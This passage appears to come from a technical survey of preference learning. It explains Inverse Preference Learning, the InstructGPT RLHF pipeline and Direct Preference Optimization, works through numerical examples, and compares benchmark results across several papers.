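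In the tests with synthetic labels, the labeller judged imagined trajectories by a rule derived from the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories used for testing, which may have inflated the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training in these environments is resource-intensive. They also did not ask people for labels. Many imagined trajectories are physically impossible, and Wang, Liu and Jin excluded such queries from their theory because people may be unable to judge them.

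## Inverse Preference Learning, 2023: one network for reward and value

Most of the algorithms so far fit a reward model to the comparisons and then learn a Q-function from its rewards, so errors in the reward model carry over into the Q-function and then the policy. *Inverse Preference Learning* (IPL; Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) trains the Q-function directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This works because, for a fixed policy, a reward function and its Q-function contain the same information.

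### From the Q-function back to the reward

The targets that PEBBLE and the Preference Transformer's pipeline use to train their Q-functions come from the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning knows the reward and solves for $Q$. The same equation also gives the reward if $Q$ and $V$ are known:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

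Suppose an action has a Q-value of 5, the next state has a value of 4.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The discounted value of the next state is 4.455, so the reward must be 0.545.

Hejna and Sadigh prove that rewards and Q-values correspond one-to-one for any fixed policy, so converting from one to the other and back returns the same numbers. For example, suppose a robot stands still, returning to the same state at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If its Q-value is 10, the reward is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, and a reward of 0.1 at every step gives a Q-value of $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. *IQ-Learn* (2021) had already used this correspondence to learn a Q-function from demonstrations.

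The policy has to stay fixed because the value of the next state depends on what the agent does there. Suppose the next state has two actions, with Q-values of 6 and 3. A policy that picks each half the time gives the state a value of 4.5, as in the example. If the policy always picks the better action, the state has a value of 6, and the same Q-value of 5 implies a reward of $5 - 5.94 = -0.94$.

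### What a comparison changes

IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. The total for clip $i$ is

$$R^i_Q = \sum_t \Big( Q(s^i_t, a^i_t) - \gamma\, V(s^i_{t+1}) \Big)$$

and the formula and its loss are otherwise unchanged. The gradient on each step's reward is therefore the same as in the earlier example, −0.269 for every step of the preferred clip A and +0.269 for every step of clip B. Since $Q$ enters the reward with a coefficient of 1, the same gradient goes straight to the Q-values of the recorded actions, which rise in A and fall in B. The label still spreads credit evenly over a clip.

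Training updates $V$ separately, without labels. If the value of the next state rises from 4.5 to 5.0 because the agent has a better action there, the implied reward of the earlier step falls from 0.545 to 0.05. If the comparisons still support a reward of 0.545, later updates raise the earlier Q-value from 5 to 5.495. Value propagates backwards through a trajectory as in Q-learning, though no network outputs a reward.

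In the offline version, all of this happens in one loop. At each training step, the algorithm:

1. draws a few labelled pairs (8 in the main experiments) and 256 transitions from the unlabelled log;
2. updates $Q$ on the labelled pairs, with a penalty described below;
3. updates $V$ on both sets of data, using the lopsided error from implicit Q-learning (IQL);
4. updates the policy on both sets by weighted imitation.

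The Preference Transformer's pipeline finishes with the comparisons before it starts to learn values. IPL keeps using them throughout the million training steps.

### Two repairs

A Q-function may fit every comparison and still belong to a poor policy, so putting the implied rewards into the formula is not enough. IPL also needs the value of the next state under the best policy, which it estimates using an existing off-policy algorithm such as IQL. With an algorithm like soft actor-critic, which improves its policy step by step, $V$ is the average Q-value of the current policy's actions, and training alternates between improving the policy and refitting $Q$.

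The other problem is the constant that comparisons of equally long clips leave undetermined. Adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every Q-value, or $100c$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Since the comparisons do not oppose this drift, the Q-values can grow without limit during training. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the squared implied rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \text{preference loss} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

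In the example with clips A and B, the rewards were 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in A and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in B. Their average is 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 from each reward makes the penalty smallest, and the predicted probability stays at 0.731. The penalty centres the rewards near zero even if the labeller would disagree, which matters when a run ends with a fall.

For a transition outside the labelled clips, the penalty is the only part of the loss that acts on $Q$ directly, and it equals the ordinary Q-learning error for a reward of zero. The algorithm therefore treats unlabelled transitions as having zero reward, except where the network generalises from labelled clips.

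When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty by setting $\lambda$ to zero, scores fell on all eight datasets they tested. The score dropped from 73.6 to 10.4 on a hopper dataset and from 59.9 to 4.9 on a walker dataset. The exact strength of a nonzero penalty mattered much less.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function that minimises the preference loss plus the penalty. A separate reward model fitted with the same penalty would have the same minimum, so in theory combining reward and value in one network does not make the policy worse.

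The proof covers the case where a table stores a separate Q-value for every state and action. It assumes that the underlying algorithm would find the best policy for any fixed reward, and that the penalised loss has a single minimum. A squared penalty ensures a single minimum if it covers every state and action. Fitting $Q$ then leads to the same implied reward $r^*$ for any fixed policy. After the algorithm improves the policy, refitting gives $r^*$ again, with Q-values at least as high as before. Repeating these steps leads to the Q-function of the best policy for $r^*$.

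The practical algorithm meets these conditions only loosely. It uses neural networks, penalises only recorded behaviour, and makes one small update to each network in turn without fitting any of them fully. As a result, the implied reward and the policy both keep changing during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward. Hejna and Sadigh call this their method's main limitation. Scores often peaked early and then declined.

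The kind of feedback also affects how well the data determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves IQ-Learn's main objective unchanged, so demonstrations alone do not determine a unique reward. Comparisons can reveal most such changes, because two clips usually start and end in different states.

### Results on human labels

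Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight of the datasets that Kim and colleagues had labelled by hand, with 100 or 500 comparisons each. They left out the mazes. They compared IPL with the Preference Transformer's published scores and with their own version of the plain reward model, whose reward depends only on the current step. All three methods used IQL to train the policy. The table shows means and standard deviations, which are over five runs in the last two columns.

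| Dataset | Preference Transformer | Plain reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay data | 84.5 ± 4.1 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 69.0 ± 33.9 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.3 ± 10.3 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
| Walker, with expert data | 110.1 ± 0.2 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled operators | 91.8 ± 5.9 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
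| Lifting a cube, mixed operators | 86.8 ± 6.0 | 90.0 ± 4.5 | 87.2 ± 5.3 |
| Moving a can, skilled operators | 69.7 ± 5.9 | 76.4 ± 3.7 | 74.8 ± 2.4 |
| Moving a can, mixed operators | 50.5 ± 6.5 | 53.6 ± 7.9 | 57.6 ± 5.0 |

IPL beat the Preference Transformer on five of the eight datasets, and both averaged 79.2. The plain reward model averaged 83.7 and beat IPL on six datasets, mostly by small margins, but by 28 points on the hopper with expert data and by 9 on the walker's replay data.

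Most of the transformer's earlier lead over the plain model came from the hopper's replay data. Hejna and Sadigh raised the plain model's score on that data from 12 to 70 by tuning it more carefully and training it on random 64-step pieces of each 100-step clip. They could not use these pieces with a transformer reward, which depends on the clip's history.

Hejna and Sadigh also emphasise that IPL's results vary less between runs. IPL's standard deviation averages 4.8 across the datasets, against 8.2 for the plain model and 9.1 for the transformer. But the gap between IPL and the plain model comes entirely from the hopper's replay data, without which the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the plain model.

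Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) did not reproduce the advantage when they reimplemented both methods in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and ran them on the same walking and hopping labels. IPL averaged 68.1 (standard deviation about 15) and the plain model averaged 77.7 (about 13). On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, using human labels and recorded human demonstrations, IPL scored 11.5 and the plain model 14.1, while a policy that only imitated the preferred clips scored 36.4.

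### Results on synthetic labels

For tests with more labels, Hejna and Sadigh built datasets for five Meta-World robot-arm tasks. Each dataset mixed noisy expert runs, noisy runs made for a different layout or a different task, and random actions. A synthetic labeller compared 500 to 4,000 pairs of clips. IPL and the plain reward model performed about equally on most tasks. On pressing a button, IPL was ahead with 1,000 or more labels (90.2% success against 78.3% with 4,000), and the plain model was ahead with 500. On the hardest task, assembling two parts, neither exceeded 6%. These figures are the peaks of the averaged learning curves, a measure that favours methods whose scores decline later in training.

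Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a harder test. They collected data on which a wrong or constant reward would not produce a good policy, and they averaged results over the last five policies of each run. With 1,000 synthetic labels on eight Meta-World tasks, IPL had an average success rate of 29.9%, compared with 43.8% for the plain reward model. The table shows four of the tasks.

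| Task | Plain reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button from above | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| The same, with a wall in the way | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| Opening a drawer | 96.5% | 28.5% |
| Sweeping | 90.8% | 38.3% |

With the same number of labels, Hejna and Sadigh's version had opened the drawer 78.7% of the time. The two teams used different data and scoring, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the method. Still, the result shows that leaving out the reward model can greatly reduce performance on tasks that an ordinary reward model learns easily.

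IPL also works online. Hejna and Sadigh combined it with PEBBLE on two difficult Meta-World tasks, using 20,000 synthetic labels. Results varied much less between runs than with ordinary PEBBLE, though they ran each method only three times.

### Fewer parameters

In the experiments with human labels, the Preference Transformer used 2,942,218 parameters across all its networks, the plain reward model used 348,426, and IPL used 278,537, about a fifth fewer than the plain model.

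Hejna and Sadigh then shrank the networks to see whether this saving matters. They replaced IQL with a simpler algorithm that has no value network and no second Q-network. IPL with layers 64 units wide had 14,025 parameters. The plain method needs an extra network, so to stay within the same total its layers could be only 35 units wide. They also tested the plain method with 64-unit layers, which took 34,892 parameters. The table gives success rates with 1,000 synthetic labels.

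| Task | IPL, 64 units | Plain, 35 units | Plain, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 93.2% | 12.6% | 57.1% |
| Sweeping a block into a hole | 63.9% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| Pressing a button | 79.8% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| Sliding a plate | 49.4% | 51.1% | 50.8% |

On the first two tasks, IPL did best at every number of labels, even against the larger plain version. On the button task, the smallest plain version did best, probably because larger reward networks overfitted. Few robots need networks this small, but the saving matters more when the reward model is itself a large language model.

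IPL also has fewer settings to tune. Training a reward model for too few or too many steps can ruin the policy, and finding the right number usually means holding back some of the human labels. IPL replaces the number of training steps, the reward network's size and its learning rate with a single setting, $\lambda$. Hejna and Sadigh still used different values for different tasks, with 0.5 for walking and hopping and 4 for the human-operated robot arm.

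### Teams of agents

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, applied the same idea to cooperating agents, such as units in the game StarCraft II. The team shares one reward, but each agent needs a policy that depends only on its own observations. Their method gives every agent its own Q-function, adds these up with learned weights, and derives the team's implied reward from the total. They prove that the preference objective then has no poor local optima in the individual Q-values, and that this no longer holds if a two-layer network combines them.

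In 19 StarCraft tasks with labels based on the quality of the play, this method won 35.1% of games on average, compared with 25.8% for imitating the preferred play and 24.4% for fitting a reward model first. The comparison with the reward-model method does not isolate the effect of learning reward and value in one network, because that method also used a different offline algorithm. Running IPL separately for each agent did worse than imitation in 14 of the 19 tasks, so how the Q-functions are combined matters a great deal.

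### What the merger keeps and removes

IPL removes the reward network, along with its separate training and the errors it passes on, but keeps most of the offline pipeline. An off-policy algorithm still estimates values, which still spread backwards from state to state. The reward can be calculated from $Q$ and $V$.

Having few labels still causes errors, however, and these errors are now in the outputs of a network, which are much larger than the rewards. In the first example, raising the Q-value by 1%, from 5 to 5.05, raises the implied reward by 9%, from 0.545 to 0.595. With a Q-value of 50 and a reward of 0.5, a 1% error in $Q$ is as large as the reward.

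Randomness adds another source of error, because the formula needs the average value of the next state but a recorded transition contains only one outcome. If the next state is equally likely to have a value of 4 or 5, the implied reward is 1.04 when the value is 4 and 0.05 when it is 5, instead of 0.545 both times. The simulated robots in the main experiments respond predictably, so those experiments are a weak test of this problem.

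It disappears when each clip is a single decision, because there is no next state and the implied reward is $Q$. Hejna and Sadigh show that if both options also start from the same state, one version of IPL reduces to Direct Preference Optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models the same year.

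## InstructGPT and Direct Preference Optimization: the pipeline in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far, and each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word. The trajectory is the finished answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

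$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of −4.6.

Two answers are easier to compare than two clips of a robot. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so neither has a better starting point. The only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens, because adding a given token always leads to the same next state. People judge the answer as a whole, so the reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, without assuming that the labeller adds up rewards step by step. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two such scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore doesn't affect any comparison, so the labels can't determine that amount, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

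The credit assignment problem remains. A response can lose a comparison because of one false sentence, but the comparison does not show which tokens training should make less likely.

### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained to predict the next word of Internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned it into InstructGPT with a pipeline that OpenAI had already tried on summaries. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, did the labelling, mostly on prompts that customers had submitted. The models are now obsolete, but later work treats the pipeline as standard.

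1. Contractors wrote good answers themselves. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. This is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT).
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the SFT model to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

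A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a ranking of 4 to 9 answers yields between 6 and 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each answer took part in up to $K-1$ separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

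In the third step, the environment presents a prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it and the episode ends. PPO also trains a value network, which starts as a copy of the reward model and estimates the final score from an unfinished answer. PPO uses these estimates to measure whether each token raised or lowered the expected score.

The policy does not maximise the score alone. Its objective contains a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the SFT model:

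$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The average of the log-ratio is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.01 and the new policy gives it 0.10. The log-ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.23. Giving this answer more often is worthwhile only if its score makes up for the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from.

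PPO made the models worse at some standard tests, such as translation and reading comprehension. Mixing in ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's original data reversed most of this decline, and the name InstructGPT refers to the models trained this way.

Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the second and third steps, collecting comparisons of the newest policy's answers each time. In practice, most of their comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from PPO policies. The policy produced new answers throughout training, as in the 2017 algorithm, but people compared few of them.

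### What the contractors preferred

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

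The judges had also labelled training data, so the model's fit to their own taste could explain part of this result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other contractors who had labelled none, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models also predicted the preferences of labellers outside their training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in it. The training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The single reward model pools their remaining disagreement, with the consequences described in the work on Pref-GUIDE and pooled fits. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

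### How far to trust the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes a policy too far against a learned reward. This would have taken a very large number of human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then used PPO to train policies on the smaller models' scores.

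The learned score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, falls to 0.98 when $d$ is 5, and is back at its starting value of 0 when $d$ is 7.4.

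Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy let the policy reach a higher learned score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score, so it acted much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Their gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people because its scores are always consistent, unlike people's judgments.

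### From the best policy back to the reward

PPO needs a reward model, a value network and a steady supply of new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same objective can be optimized by training the policy directly on the comparisons. Their method, DPO, merges the second and third stages, fitting a reward and training a policy.

The derivation starts from the penalised objective above, for one prompt and a known reward. Moving a little probability onto an answer $y$ changes the objective at a rate of

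$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta$$

At the best policy $\pi^*$, this rate must be the same for every answer the reference policy can write. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. The $-\beta$ is the same for all answers anyway, so the rest must equal some number that depends only on the prompt. If we call that number $\beta \log Z(x)$, then

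$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

which is the same as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards of 0.1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 52.5% of the time when $\beta = 1$.

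The *normaliser* $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it means summing over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. A comparison never needs it, however. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss for the pair is

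$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Every quantity in this loss is a probability that the two language models can calculate.

Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, each plus the same unknown constant. The constant cancels in the difference, which is 0.3, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.554$. At the start of training, when the policy is still a copy of the reference, both log-ratios are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

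The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other with equal strength, here $0.1 \times (1 - 0.574) \approx 0.043$. This strength decreases as the policy predicts the label more confidently. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that without this decrease, the language model could degenerate.

A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference. To predict a preference with 90% probability at $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios must differ by 22, which multiplies the odds of writing the preferred answer instead of the other by about 3.5 billion. At $\beta = 1$, a factor of 9 is enough. A difference of 22 is large for a whole answer, but over answers of 200 tokens it is only about 0.11 per token.

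Inverse Preference Learning makes a similar change of variables, but it calculates the reward from a Q-function, while DPO calculates it from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that DPO's version loses no generality under mild assumptions, because for any reward function, some policy has log-ratios that match it, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt.

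### The first results

In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. For Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. For news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. People comparing the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time, although two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

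In a third test, the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. That version of PPO was maximising the right quantity, so its lower score suggests poor optimisation. On dialogue, the team used an existing PPO model that did no better than the base model it started from, so the comparison is weak evidence about PPO.

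### Answers nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that a bad policy can minimise DPO's loss. Their example has three possible answers. The reference policy writes the first and second with probability 0.5 each and never writes the third, and the only label prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability 0. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes the first. The penalised objective rules out the policy that writes the third answer, because the reference policy gives that answer a probability of 0.

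The example is extreme, since DPO training starts from the reference and has no reason to move to an answer that the reference never produces. But the underlying problem is real, because the DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of recorded answers. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability that training takes from a losing answer may go to an answer nobody has compared. PPO applies its penalty to the answers that the policy generates, including new ones. In a small test with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unlabelled answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unlabelled answers, but the penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

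Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on language models. In the iterated version of DPO, the latest model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and the next round trains on the new pairs. The programming row is for a model with 34 billion parameters, and the other rows are for one with 7 billion.

| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
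|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers to risky prompts | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the same prompts, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. In the programming experiment, automated tests determined which solutions were correct, so the results are weak evidence about learning from human comparisons. They do show that DPO can fail badly, because after one pass over pairs of correct and incorrect programs, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

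DPO's safety results depended heavily on the training data. When DPO started from a model trained on general instructions, the resulting model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Further supervised training on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%. The rate rose to 95.8% when pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers were also removed.

PPO's results depended heavily on its settings. With a small batch size, the model trained with PPO solved 18.0% of introductory programming problems, down from 38.6% for the supervised model it started from. Larger batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the current one raised this to 44.4%. DPO may therefore have beaten PPO in some early comparisons because PPO was badly tuned.

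### Data against algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter starting model with each algorithm on the same comparisons. Over five datasets and a broad set of benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3) but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

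The choice of dataset mattered much more. DPO trained on 14 different datasets produced average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, while the supervised model scored 56.8, so training on some of them made the model worse. Comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote between two models' answers, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The best dataset contained synthetic labels that scored each answer separately on several aspects of quality. The best human-labelled dataset was more than twice as large but led to an average score about three points lower.

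A later comparison, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), also finds little difference between the algorithms. It averages scores over eight kinds of question for three families of models. DPO, PPO and the base model without either kind of training scored 4.70, 4.94 and 4.84 in one family; 6.45, 6.23 and 6.33 in another; and 7.39, 7.37 and 7.35 in the third. Neither kind of training changed the scores much, so the benchmark is a weak test of which is better.

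The remaining argument for DPO is that it costs less. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of both approaches, estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much as training with DPO. It recommends PPO when the comparisons cover few kinds of answer, and DPO when they are varied and of high quality.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

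Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to PPO also fitted these results. With a small $\beta$, quality often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data and declined for the rest of the first pass. The smallest models deteriorated fastest. The variant that uses a squared error instead of the logistic loss was less prone to this decline, perhaps because a squared error also penalises too large a gap between the two answers.

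Neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the model ordered correctly was clearly related to the quality of its summaries, so someone training with DPO needs an outside judge to decide when to stop.

Removing the reward model therefore does not solve the underlying problem. The comparisons contain accidental patterns as well as real preferences, such as longer answers often winning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on length. Correcting for length changed when quality peaked but did not stop the later decline.

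### Asking about the current policy's answers

The endless rallies in Pong came from labels that covered only an untrained policy's behaviour. A fixed set of answers creates a similar problem for language models, although the starting policy is much more competent. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the source of the answers matters when all else is equal. Both versions of their algorithm used the squared-error loss and started from the same human comparisons. The offline version trained on these comparisons directly, while the online version fitted a preference model to them and used it to label pairs of answers that the current policy had written.

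The online version did better on all four datasets at the same KL divergence, and its best result was also higher. It used no extra human labels, so the gain came from applying the old labels to new answers. Neither the greater variety of online answers nor the quality of the offline ones explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. The offline policies were better at identifying which of two recorded answers people had preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. Offline training improved when it used answers close to those the starting policy would write, which amounts to imitating the first round of online training.

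*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compares different schedules for updating the model that generates DPO's training answers. Training starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. A copy of the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair for DPO. After every $s$ training updates, the copy is updated to the current model's parameters. Offline DPO never updates the copy, while fully online DPO updates it after every step.

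They also tested *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an on-policy method related to PPO that has no value network. It samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so scores of 3, 5 and 7 give advantages of −2, 0 and +2. The table shows results on two sets of user requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Updates between renewals | AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard score |
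|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never renewed | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added about 30 points on one benchmark and 23 on the other. Differences between the online methods were much smaller and depended on the judge. With GPT-4o, a different version of GPT-4, as the judge, GRPO scored highest on Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answer, offline DPO solved 53.7% of one test set, and every semi-online or online method solved between 57% and 59%. Generating new answers only once every 100 updates was enough to reach that range. This is also practical, because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for the latest parameters.

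By comparison, changing the loss but not the data brings small gains. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proposes a loss that beat DPO's win rate by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval and 3.7 points on Arena-Hard. The model and settings differ from Meta's, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

### When a model does the comparing

In the Meta experiments, a reward model scored the replies to user requests, a program checked the mathematics, and GPT-4 judged the result, so no person compared answers. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on both kinds of task in one run, which improved the average over all the tests and produced better replies to user requests than training with the reward model's scores alone. An online variant of DPO in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) likewise takes its new labels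 from a preference model, and in each of three rounds it mixes the new pairs with half of an existing dataset. Such models can label every new answer at little cost, but any mistake they make reaches the policy without a person seeing the pair.

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model's judgments to train a research agent. The agent answers difficult questions by searching the web, opening pages and running code. Its trajectory includes its reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In a sample of the training questions, a stronger model needed about 11 tool calls per question.

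The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 33,000 successful trajectories that stronger models produced. This model then attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. For each task, the team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept only the pairs whose scores clearly differed. It then trained the model with DPO on the resulting 21,000 pairs.

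The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on six benchmarks. WebExplorer is a competing agent of the same size, trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
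| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

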